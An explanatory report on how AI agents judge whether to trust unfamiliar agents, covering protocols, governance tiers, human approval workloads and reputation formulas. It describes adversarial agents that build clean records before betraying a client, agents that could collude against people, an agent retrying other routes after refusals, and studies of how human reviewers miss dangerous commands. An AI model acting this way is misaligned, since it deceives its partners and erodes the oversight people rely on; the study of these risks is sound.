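# How AI agents decide whether to trust agents they have never dealt with, and why this limits the size of multi-agent systems

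## What it means for one AI agent to trust a stranger

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, observes the result and repeats until it finishes or gives up. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. An agent can also hand part of its work to another agent, including one that a different organisation built and runs. Trust between agents is about when to hand over work, which is hardest to decide when the other agent is one it has never dealt with.

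Suppose a machinery company's purchasing agent receives a forty-page contract in Polish from a supplier. The agent searches an online directory and finds a translation agent that offers to do the job in ten minutes for $30, paid in advance. Neither the company nor its purchasing agent has dealt with the translation agent before. To accept, the purchasing agent has to send the money and the contract, which lists prices the company keeps from its competitors. The supplier's offer expires within the hour, no employee is watching, and the purchasing agent will decide in a few seconds.

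The company is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. The purchasing agent is the delegator, and the translation agent would be the delegatee. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that a delegator hands over authority and responsibility along with part of the job. If the translation agent leaks the prices, the company bears the loss. A person could approve the connection beforehand, but approving every connection takes a lot of time as their number grows.

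Two open protocols already cover the mechanics of connecting agents to tools and to each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, lets a server list the tools and data that an agent can use. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets agents advertise their skills, authenticate each other, exchange messages and follow a task through to completion. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes MCP as defining what an agent can do and A2A as defining which agent handles a given task. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) observes that A2A leaves vetting and risk policy to whoever deploys it, so the protocol does not establish whether the chosen agent should be trusted with the task.

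### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

Tomašev and colleagues define trust as how strongly the delegator believes that the other agent can do the job within the stated constraints and in line with the unstated intent. The unstated intent matters because a contract may not cover everything the delegator wants. If the purchasing agent asked only for an accurate translation by a certain time, the translator could meet both terms and then sell the price list without breaking any written instruction.

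Tomašev and colleagues use "reputation" to mean the public and verifiable history of an agent's past actions, which others use to predict its conduct. Trust is private and depends on the task. They also describe trust as a threshold that the delegator sets, which does not quite match their definition of it as a belief. The two descriptions are consistent if the delegator first estimates how likely the delegatee is to do the job properly and then compares that estimate with the threshold for the job. A translation agent with a good record on restaurant menus could meet the threshold for another menu but fall well below the threshold for a confidential contract.

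Trustworthiness is how reliable the delegatee actually is, whatever anyone believes. All three can differ. The Polish translator may be honest and skilled but have no record because it started last week. Another may have thousands of good reviews, all from accounts its own operator controls. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for matching the level of trust to the delegatee's true abilities. A company that trusts too much risks theft or bad work, while one that trusts too little may pay for unnecessary checks or turn away a good translator.

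To say that the purchasing agent trusts a stranger is shorthand for saying that it makes an estimate, or applies a rule, and then sends the file. Researchers have tried to formalize such estimates since the 1990s. Hu and Rong trace the effort to Stephen Marsh, who in 1994 represented trust as a quantity that an agent updates with experience. Many later models took the same approach. In *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014), for example, trust is an agent's prediction that another will provide good service, which it bases on the outcomes of earlier dealings and revises as new ones arrive.

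A model that bases trust on past dealings has nothing to update when the other agent is a stranger. Forming a justified initial level of trust without that history is called trust bootstrapping. The delegator has to get evidence from other parties or arrange the deal so that less evidence is needed.

Unlike older software, a language model can follow instructions hidden in a document it reads. Because of this attack, known as prompt injection, an agent with an excellent record can go wrong on the next file it opens. Its operator can also replace the underlying model without changing the agent's name. Hu and Rong therefore recommend that trust should not simply accumulate, and that a delegator should put an agent back on probation after a major update.

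### The alternatives to hiring a stranger

Tomašev and colleagues list four options for an agent with a task, such as the purchasing agent. It can do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, use an outside agent it already trusts, or use a new agent it has never worked with. They take the comparison from transaction cost economics, which explains why firms do some work in-house and buy the rest. In that theory, contracting with outsiders adds the costs of negotiation, monitoring and uncertainty to the price.

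Each option for translating the contract has a drawback. If the purchasing agent does it itself, it avoids the expense and effort of hiring another agent, but language models are prone to overconfidence and it may misjudge its command of Polish legal terms. The purchasing agent already knows how well the company's own sub-agent translates, but the answer may be poorly. The outside translator that did well last month may be busy or charge $200. The newcomer is cheap and quick, but its $30 price doesn't include the work of finding out whether it is any good.

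The extra checking a stranger requires often decides whether an agent delegates to it. Tomašev and colleagues note that higher trust lets a delegator do less monitoring and verification, so a stranger has to be better or cheaper than the familiar agent by enough to justify the added work. They also note that for a short, routine and unimportant task, the overhead of careful delegation can exceed the value of the task, and the agent should proceed without it.

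A delegator that works only with agents it knows cannot benefit from a better newcomer, and established agents could charge what they liked. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of a risk across the system. When many delegators rely on the same few delegatees, the delegators' failures become correlated, and one fault can disrupt them all.

### Three settings for the same decision

How much the purchasing agent must find out for itself depends on who has already set rules for the translator. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

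Under singular governance, one organisation deploys all the agents, chooses their goals and permissions, and has authority over the whole system. The company can trust its translator because it knows where the translator came from and whom it works for. Things still go wrong, mostly through error. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from agents miscoordinating with each other.

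Federated governance covers several organisations that deploy agents into a shared environment under common rules. Contractual rules settle obligations, liability and disputes, while technical rules cover matters such as common message formats and a shared identity system. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which two national regulators handle as routine because both work within an international framework. Their examples include a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns while keeping their customer data to themselves. Trust in this tier is mediated, so if the Polish translator sells through a marketplace that binds its members to a code of conduct, the purchasing agent can rely on the marketplace. In exchange, the purchasing agent's principal gives up some control, because it cannot inspect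 the other side's agent or reverse on its own what has crossed the boundary between organisations.

Open environments have no common authority. Some participants may adopt shared standards voluntarily, but the purchasing agent cannot assume that the translator has done so. Reid and colleagues describe trust between principals in these environments as "verified or absent".

This third tier is the hardest for several reasons. The delegator may not know which principal the other agent serves, what that principal wants, or even whether the other party is an AI agent. Watching its behavior is of limited help, because evidence accumulates only over repeated dealings and an adversary can fake it. For example, a translator could complete ten cheap jobs faultlessly to get the eleventh, which contains the price list. Reid and colleagues call this pattern last-mile betrayal. When something goes wrong,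 the delegator struggles to tell a clumsy partner from a hostile one, because a mistranslated liability clause looks the same either way. Registries and rating systems might help, but the agents they list can attack them.

Reid and colleagues therefore advise an organisation in this tier to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it first appears. They see two ways to act on that assumption. The organisation can restrict its agent so tightly that a bad partner can do little damage, which also makes the agent less useful. Or it can give the agent wide freedom and connect it to voluntary shared infrastructure for identity and reputation, most of which is still immature.

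Few businesses have gone that far. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, and found that organisations rarely design their agents to coordinate with one another and that most public-facing agents have narrow duties. The sample was selected from one fast-moving market, so it gives an impression of these practices but can't show how common they are. Consumers have moved faster. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, can check in to flights and work through customer-service systems on the open web without a list of approved counterparties. A company that built its service desk for human customers may already be dealing with unknown agents without having decided to.

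### Six grounds for trust

Provenance, mediation and verification describe trust at the level of whole systems. Hu and Rong start from the individual deal and compare six things on which a delegator can rely:

- Brief: a signed credential about the agent, for instance from a translators' association that tested it.
- Claim: the agent's own description of its skills and policies, which nobody has checked.
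- Proof: cryptographic or hardware evidence that a particular computation ran as stated.
- Stake: money that the agent forfeits if it is found to have misbehaved.
- Reputation: ratings and feedback from those who dealt with the agent before.
- Constraint: technical limits on what the agent can reach or do, whatever its intentions.

Constraint differs from the other items in the list, and Hu and Rong call it a substitute for trust. If the purchasing agent removes the prices from the contract before sending it, the translator's honesty matters less.

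None of the six would settle the case alone. The association's credential may be out of date. Any translator, trustworthy or not, could make the same claim about itself. A proof could establish that a named model processed the file inside sealed hardware, but the translation could still be wrong. A deposit deters a leak only if somebody can detect the leak and the deposit exceeds what a competitor would pay for the prices. A newcomer has no reputation, and an established translator's reputation is slow to reflect a change for the worse. Constraint cannot stop a translator from reading the text it has to translate.

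Hu and Rong compare protocol designs and known types of attack, and conclude that no single mechanism is enough. For actions with serious consequences, they would require both proof and stake, use credentials to establish identity, and treat reputation as a supplementary signal. They show where each mechanism can fail, but do not measure how often it does in practice.

The comparison also explains why existing protocols suit some tiers better than others. A2A relies mainly on claims and constraints, with some support from certificates. Hu and Rong judge this adequate inside companies that know the participants in advance, but weak in open settings. *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain from August 2025, is meant for agents that deal with each other "without pre-existing trust". It offers public registries for identity, feedback and independent validation. Its designers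 want checks to be stricter when more is at risk, so a medical diagnosis would need stronger checks than a pizza order. Hu and Rong caution that these protections are optional, so they do little unless the other party insists on them.

### Why ARIA funds coordination

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, wants to build the tools that agents still lack for interacting securely in untrusted environments. Its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme to do this. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), argues that agents need three things before they can act for people: enough intelligence for the task, alignment with their users' preferences, and the ability to coordinate with parties whose aims differ from their own. Industry is already working on intelligence and alignment. ARIA chose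 coordination, where it believes it can make progress "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

Finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them all take time and money. ARIA expects shared trust infrastructure to cut these transaction costs and let an agent deal safely with more parties. It objects to the easiest alternative, in which both agents go through one large platform, because that platform would control identity, rules and fees, and could see everything that passed between them.

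ARIA's position that coordination can be separated from alignment is open to dispute. In its favour, a spending limit or a valid proof works the same way whatever the other agent is disposed to do. But Hu and Rong observe that an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy, and ARIA itself lists the danger that agents skilled in cryptography could use it to collude against people. ARIA plans to test its approach at a physical site in Britain, where agents will run small businesses that trade with one another while rival teams earn rewards for exposing their weaknesses. The site is due to open in early 2027, according to the *Scaling Trust* website.

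## Why approving every connection by hand limits growth

Suppose an employee must approve every connection between two agents before either can hand work to the other. Each of n agents can connect with n − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 possible connections. Ten agents have 45 possible connections, and 1,000 agents have 499,500. At two minutes per approval, approving all 499,500 would take 16,650 hours, or about eight years of one person's full-time work. Adding one more agent would create 1,000 more possible connections, which would take about 33 hours to approve.

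Most of those pairs will never meet. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) applies the same formula to teams of software agents and notes that it counts potential relationships, which can far outnumber actual exchanges. The machinery company has no reason to approve a link between its payroll agent and a Polish translator in advance. It could instead review each connection when one of its agents first tries to hire a particular stranger. The workload would then depend on how often its agents meet new ones.

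### How many agents one reviewer can serve

If each agent delegates 50 tasks a day and 2% of them go to agents it has never dealt with, each agent would need one approval a day. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on approvals, at two minutes each, could handle 180 agents.

In general, one reviewer can serve at most N = R / (d × s × m) agents, where R is the reviewer's minutes per day, d is the number of tasks each agent delegates per day, s is the share of those tasks that goes to unfamiliar agents, and m is the minutes per approval. The table keeps R at 360 and varies the other inputs, all of which are invented for illustration.

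| Tasks delegated per agent per day | Share to strangers | Minutes per approval | Agents per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 2 | 180 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2 | 1,800 |
| 50 | 10% | 2 | 36 |
| 50 | 2% | 10 | 36 |
| 500 | 2% | 2 | 18 |

Under this policy, the work grows in proportion to the number of agents, much more slowly than if it grew with the number of pairs. On the first row's assumptions, a company with 1,000 agents would need six reviewers. Some companies can afford that, so approval by hand does not stop growth outright. But the cost per agent does not fall as the system grows, and it rises steeply if agents delegate more often or if a proper check takes ten minutes. Rules that let routine tasks through without review would reduce the number of approvals.

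Whether an approval is worth its cost also depends on the task. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a two-minute approval costs $1. That is little to pay to protect a confidential contract, but more than the price of many small services that agents buy.

### One admission for each agent

The company can save work by sharing approvals. Once an employee has approved the Polish translator for the purchasing agent, the sales agent can use it without another review. A marketplace could do the same for all its members by admitting each agent once. With 1,000 agents, it would admit 1,000 agents instead of approving up to 499,500 pairs. If approving a pair takes two minutes, the marketplace could spend almost 17 hours on each admission without doing more work in total.

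That comparison overstates how much reviewer time admission saves, because most pairs of agents never meet and so never need approval. At two minutes per approval, an agent that has one first meeting a day uses 60 minutes of review in 30 days. If its operator replaces the underlying model every month and each readmission takes an hour, admission takes as much reviewer time as approving the meetings one by one. But an hour-long examination can uncover more than 30 two-minute checks would, and it happens before anyone needs the agent, so no task has to wait for it.

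The admitting body has to find out who operates each agent, test the agent, notice when the operator changes it, and remove it if it misbehaves. Members accept the body's word without further proof, which makes it a trust root. If it wrongly admits an agent, all 999 other members are at risk, whereas a reviewer who wrongly approves a single connection puts only one delegator at risk. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) design a payment protocol that starts from a set of trust roots, which they have to assume are honest.

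Admission also cannot settle every task. The purchasing agent would still have to decide whether an admitted translator should see the price list.

### What reviewers miss

The bound depends on how many approvals a person can give, regardless of whether they notice problems. The most detailed measurements of how people respond to approval requests come from coding agents, which often ask users to approve individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so we can't infer from this figure alone how many dangerous ones users approve.

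Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer.

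Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not risking their own work, so they may have been less careful than an employee would be. Evidence from real use also favors the classifier, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users can choose between the two modes, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

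Participants did better, but still poorly, in a separate experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). They saw requests for actions that went beyond what the agent's task required. In the condition with a human in the loop, they approved 96 of 238 requests, or 40.3%. Participants approved 46.1% in a second condition, called AUTO, and 66.8% when they had written their own permission rules beforehand. Those rules affected which actions reached the participants, so the 66.8% figure does not show that writing rules made people less careful.

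Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such lapses to approval fatigue, in which people gradually pay less attention to what they approve. Many users avoid the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not include enough information for the user to decide. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. A request to approve an unknown translation agent for $30 could be just as uninformative.

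Repeated approvals also do not show that a partner has earned trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent try another route each time. If the purchasing agent did the same, it would propose another translator after each rejection, so careful reviewers would get more requests to review.

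These findings lower the illustrative bound. A reviewer who takes two minutes per approval finishes the fiftieth after 100 minutes, with more than four hours of the shift left. If the company stopped reviews there to preserve the reviewer's attention, one person could serve 50 agents instead of 180, and would still miss a lot.

The studies tested how people approve commands and other actions, however, and people may pay more attention when approving a new business partner. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do push back when requests are less frequent and describe something they can judge. A company that asks people to review only a few consequential partners might therefore get much better reviews than the experiments imply.

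Checking finished work is not an easy substitute for approving each connection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. This supervision takes more of the reviewer's time per task.

### How many agents a person can supervise

Management researchers use "span of control" for the number of workers a manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, asking how many a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the number to vary with the task. Looser supervision is acceptable for routine work, while critical work justifies the expense of having each expert oversee fewer agents.

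Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research up to August 2026 and found no established threshold for how many agents a person can supervise. They also warn that a person who sees every call an agent makes may miss the one that matters. The investor Tunguz reports barely managing four agents at once, losing track of which was doing what and throwing away half the work. That is one person's experience, and it concerns continuous supervision, which demands more than approving a partner agent once.

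Figures for human teams do not transfer well to agents either. Using data from 92,252 teams, Gallup concluded that the ideal number of employees per manager depends on how engaged the team is, how much other work the manager does, whether the manager suits the role, and how often employees get meaningful feedback. An agent has no engagement to measure, and it can produce work much faster than an employee.

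*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that human oversight is hardest to scale when work is quick to do but slow to check, and that agents already act faster and more often than the legally responsible person can control. With the Polish contract, for example, the translator needs ten minutes, but the company would need a lawyer who reads Polish to check the result.

### What waiting costs

An agent that needs approval has to stop until someone answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that frequent requests prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted the automatic classifier, people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Those people may already have been more productive, so this is an uncertain estimate of how much waiting reduces output.

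Requests arrive at irregular intervals, so some have to wait in a queue before their two-minute review. The limit of 180 agents assumes the reviewer is busy every minute, which makes the queue long. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from request to answer is m / (1 − u), where m is the average review time and u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. If reviews average two minutes, the average time to an answer is 4 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 20 minutes at 90%, and 40 minutes at 95%. To keep that average at 4 minutes, the reviewer can handle only 90 agents instead of 180.

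Delays add up along a chain of delegations. The Polish translator might pass the liability clauses to a legal specialist, which might hire a third agent to check citations. If all three handovers involve strangers, and each delegator's reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the contract waits an average of an hour, by which time the supplier's offer has probably expired.

Most handovers go to familiar agents, but the more handovers a job has, the more likely it is to reach an unfamiliar one. If each handover independently has a 2% chance of going to an unfamiliar agent, a job with 20 handovers has a 33% chance of stopping for approval at least once. If it stops on a Friday evening, it may have to wait until Monday for someone to approve the connection.

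### Teams stay small even when trust is complete

Some limits on multi-agent systems apply even if every agent trusts every other. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs. In the second, an orchestrator directed the agents. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with debate. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts, and the same total computing budget so that teams could not win simply by doing more work.

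The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Its current version covers 260 configurations. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an earlier version with 180.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, the best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent, because its members could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the worst kind of team did 70.0% worse than a single agent. Across all teams and benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse on average. They helped little, or did harm, on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

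Kim and colleagues found that coordination used up much of the budget. Teams needed 58% to 515% more turns (exchanges of reasoning and response) than a single agent. They fitted the total number of turns as T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents, so doubling a team roughly triples the turns. With a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for its own reasoning.

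That limit is less firm than the formula implies, because the fit uses averages for each kind of team, and teams of the same size varied widely. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, one Google model did best with seven. The researchers' broader model for predicting performance explained only about 37% of the variation in configurations not used to fit it. A team with a larger budget could also support more members.

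The best group size differed between later experiments. Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. Teams of around eight used the fewest tokens (units of text) per agent, though total use kept rising with team size, and the measure does not cover the quality of the applications. In Pavlova and Tanaka's *Flag Game* (2026), each agent sees a fragment of a hidden flag, and the group tries to identify the country by exchanging guesses. Accuracy peaked at 16 agents, and larger groups more often split between the right country and one with a similar flag. Pavlova and Tanaka kept the model deliberately simple and warn against drawing conclusions from it about deployed systems.

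Adding agents can use more tokens without adding much information. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, and that one model's accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27.45% as the team grew from one to eight. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows how to predict this from a small trial by estimating how many members contribute independent evidence. In some teams that number reaches a fixed limit, and any members added after that only repeat what others have found.

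All these limits concern agents that work together on one job. They do not restrict how many separate jobs a company can run, or how many partners its agents use over a year. A company could divide 1,000 agents into 250 teams of four, and any team might still need an outside translator.

### Payments that nobody approves

Many agents already buy from strangers without a person approving each one. They often use x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a single request to a server. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, describes a typical exchange in which the server sends a price, the program signs a payment, and the answer comes back within about a second. TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain transactions, points out that no person reviews the payment between the signature and the transfer.

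Approving a tiny x402 payment by hand can cost more than the payment itself, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. Zhang and colleagues report that x402 handled over 160 million payments in the year before June 2026, and that blockchain registries listed more than 550,000 agent identities by October. These numbers are only weak evidence against the idea that a lack of trust holds agents back, because the payments are so small. Visa counts 109.6 million x402 transactions since the protocol's launch in May 2025, with an adjusted value of about $15.0 million, or 14 cents each. In the week of August 17, 2026, according to Cryptopolitan, 8.7 million transfers moved $367,950, or about 4 cents each. A $1 review would cost more than twenty times that week's average payment.

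The totals also overstate how much agents trade. Forkast cites an estimate from Artemis Analytics that about half of x402 transactions are artificial, because one wallet is both buyer and seller or the money returns to where it started. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) argues that even careful measurement can only put bounds on genuine demand. The blockchain does not record whether an AI agent or an ordinary program controls a wallet. Registration is an even weaker sign of activity. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found only 445 active wallets among 20,922 registered identities that advertised MCP services.

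The same study suggests that few possible partners ever deal with each other. On Base, the blockchain that carries much of the x402 traffic, it counted 11.64 million payments between 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, who could form about 1.42 billion pairs. Even if every payment had been between a different pair, only 0.8% of the possible pairs would have dealt with each other. A system that required approval for every possible pair would therefore spend nearly all its effort on pairs that never do.

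The number of cheap purchases can therefore grow without anyone approving the sellers, since a bad purchase costs the buyer a few cents. These purchases are little help in deciding whether the company should send its contract to the Polish translator, because the fee is only $30 but a leak of the contract's prices could cost the company far more. Low demand may also help explain why deals like the translation are rare today, since few of the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted design their agents to coordinate at all.

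Approval by hand limits how much work a company can safely delegate to new partners in other organisations when a mistake would be serious and no shared body has already examined them. The company can still run many agents of its own, use the same outside partners repeatedly, and make purchases too small to matter. To delegate more to new partners, it has to pay for more reviewers, accept longer waits, or find evidence that lets an agent make the decision itself.

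## Deciding whether a stranger is worth the risk

An agent that can hire a stranger without asking a person needs a rule for weighing the likely gain against the possible loss. Suppose the purchasing agent has removed the confidential prices from the Polish contract, so the main danger is that the company will rely on a mistranslated clause. The amounts below are invented and are in units of the translator's $30 fee. A good translation before the offer expires is worth 10 units to the company, and relying on a bad one costs 100. The best alternative is to use the company's own sub-agent, which is worth 4 units after costs because its Polish is weaker.

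### When hiring beats the alternative

Let p be the chance that the translator does the job properly, V the value of a success, L the loss from a failure, f the fee, and A the value of the best alternative. The purchasing agent should hire the translator if

pV − (1 − p)L − f > A

With the amounts above, this becomes 10p − 100(1 − p) − 1 > 4, so p must exceed 95.5%. Hiring a translator that gets nine jobs in ten right would lose the company 2 units per job on average, because one failure cancels the value of ten successes.

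The threshold drops if the purchasing agent can check the translation before anyone relies on it. A check that costs c and catches a share d of failures changes the rule to

pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − f − c > A

If the check costs 1 unit and catches 95% of failures, the expected loss from a failure falls from 100 units to 5, and p only has to exceed 73.3%. This assumes the company gets nothing when the check rejects a translation. If it still has time to use its own sub-agent after a rejection, the threshold falls to 64.3%. A check that sometimes rejects good work would raise the threshold.

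The check also makes a poor estimate of p less harmful. Overestimating p by one percentage point overstates the value of hiring by 1.1 units without the check, which is more than the fee, but by only 0.15 units with it.

In *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2011) gave simulated agents a rule for this decision. Each agent works out the best terms it could offer every candidate and picks the candidate with the highest expected value. If that value is no better than the value of abstaining, the agent abstains, which can mean hiring nobody or handing over a less risky task, such as a contract's delivery schedule without its liability clauses.

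Expected value is an average, so it suits a company that makes many such decisions and can absorb an occasional loss. A company that could go bankrupt from a single failure should require a higher p than the formula gives.

### Turning a record into a probability

The rule needs a value for p, and one way to get it is to count how an agent's earlier jobs turned out. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, base this count on the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of p is. For an agent with r successes and s failures, the average of the curve is

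(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, the count starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Before any real jobs, every value of p is equally plausible (a uniform prior), so the average is 50%. Seven real successes and one real failure raise it to 80%.

A translator with 20 clean jobs and no failures scores 21/22, which is the break-even point without a check. With the check, two clean jobs are enough, because they give a score of 75%. The next table shows how both requirements change with the size of the loss, all else being equal.

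| Loss from a failure | p needed without a check | Clean jobs to reach it | p needed with the check | Clean jobs to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 1 | 60.2% | 1 |
| 10 | 75.0% | 2 | 61.9% | 1 |
| 100 | 95.5% | 20 | 73.3% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 200 | 93.3% | 13 |

When a failure costs only 1 unit, the check raises the threshold because it costs more than it saves. When a failure costs 100 units, the company does better with the check until the translator has completed 93 clean jobs, long after the translator has reached break-even without it.

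A single failure more than doubles the number of successes the translator needs, from 20 to 41 to reach the unchecked threshold and from two to five to reach the checked one.

The starting value of 50% reflects a lack of information, not a measurement of how many translation agents are competent or honest. The decision depends heavily on this value. At 50%, a complete stranger would be worth 0.5 units with the check, less than the 4 units from the company's own sub-agent. If the company had no alternative, the threshold with the check would fall to 46.7%, and the purchasing agent should hire the stranger at once.

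### How a cheat exploits the count

The Beta count treats an agent's jobs as tosses of one weighted coin, with the same p every time. But p can change even for an honest agent, for example when its operator replaces the underlying model. To allow for such changes, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new result arrives.

Forgetting limits how much trust an agent can ever earn. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses the method with language-model agents that negotiate repeatedly. The model only counts events in the public transcript, and ordinary code turns the counts into a trust score. Because old evidence loses weight over time, the score stays between 1/12 and 11/12. In the example above, a purchasing agent whose trust is capped at 11/12 (91.7%) could never justify hiring the translator without a check, however long the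 translator's record.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, in which evidence about an agent counts for less as it ages. An inactive agent keeps its average score, but the score rests on less evidence, so new results change it more.

Neither kind of fading stops an agent that chooses when to misbehave. In the example, a translator that has done 41 good jobs can then cheat on one job in every 22 without its score ever dropping below the unchecked threshold. If those failures fell at random, 21 successes and one loss of 100 units would leave the company with 88 units after fees, the same as it would get from using its own sub-agent 22 times. But the translator can wait to cheat until a job on which the company stands to lose 1,000 units, and then the company has a net loss of 812 units over the 22 jobs.

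The purchasing agent could demand a longer record for the larger job, and the table suggests 200 clean jobs. That would deter a human translator, who might need years to complete them, but software that translates a contract in ten minutes could finish them in about 33 hours and earn $6,000 in fees.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a malicious agent can always find a cycle of good and bad conduct that exploits probabilistic trust models indefinitely. Three other well-known models can be exploited in the same way, but no single cycle works forever against a fifth model, AER.

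Many trust models looked safer than they were because researchers had tested them on sellers that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, put strategic sellers into a simulated marketplace and found that they could cheat successfully without knowing which trust system the buyers used. Several of their tactics apply directly to agents:

- A seller builds a record on small sales and saves its cheating for a large one, as in last-mile betrayal. This works if the system counts all sales equally.
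- A seller that plans to leave the market cheats as much as it can, because it no longer needs its reputation.
- A seller cheats many buyers before the first of them notices. In the simulation, buyers learned the outcome of a sale after 14 days.
- A seller with a bad record opens a new account. Under the Beta count, a newcomer at 50% outranks anyone with more failures than successes.

People used the first tactic on eBay before researchers modelled it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting there for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

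Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from valuable transactions, so that a seller cannot build a strong record from trivial ones. This makes the first tactic harder but does not deter a seller that is about to leave. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can also inflate its record more subtly, by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Its success rate then reveals little about how it would handle a hard one.

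A good record is better evidence of skill than of honesty. A translator that doesn't know Polish legal terms cannot produce 20 good translations of contracts, but a dishonest one can do so and still cheat on the next job. The purchasing agent can therefore use the count mainly to judge the risk of incompetence. To protect itself from deliberate cheating, it has to make cheating less profitable or limit how much a cheat could take.

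### Judging newcomers by their features

A delegator that has dealt with similar agents before can do better than start every newcomer at 50%. Burnett, Norman and Sycara proposed in 2010 that agents learn stereotypes, which link visible features of past partners to how those partners behaved. They developed the idea in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (2013), where agents also share their stereotypes. For a translation agent, the features might include its operator, the model it runs on, and the marketplace that lists it.

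Suppose nine in ten jobs by agents from one marketplace have gone well, and the purchasing agent gives that record the same weight as ten jobs by the agent it is assessing. A newcomer from that marketplace then starts with an estimated success rate of 90%. It passes the threshold for checked work immediately and needs 12 clean jobs instead of 20 to reach the threshold for unchecked work.

There is some evidence that such priors improve predictions. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) groups agents by their features and estimates a Beta distribution for each group. When it also used part of an agent's own history, this method predicted behaviour better than EigenTrust, an algorithm that combines everyone's ratings into one global score.

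Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that a delegator needs enough past dealings to form a stereotype, so a company that has never hired an outside translator has none to apply. The delegator must also judge how much weight to give the group. A feature helps only if a dishonest newcomer cannot easily copy it.

Judging newcomers by their group's record hurts good agents from groups with poor records. If only three in ten jobs by agents from another marketplace have gone well, an excellent translator listed there starts with an estimated 30% chance of doing a job well. With the check, it would need 17 clean jobs to qualify, compared with two if the purchasing agent had ignored where it came from. It may never get the first of those jobs. If the purchasing agent hires nobody from that marketplace, it will see no evidence against its stereotype.

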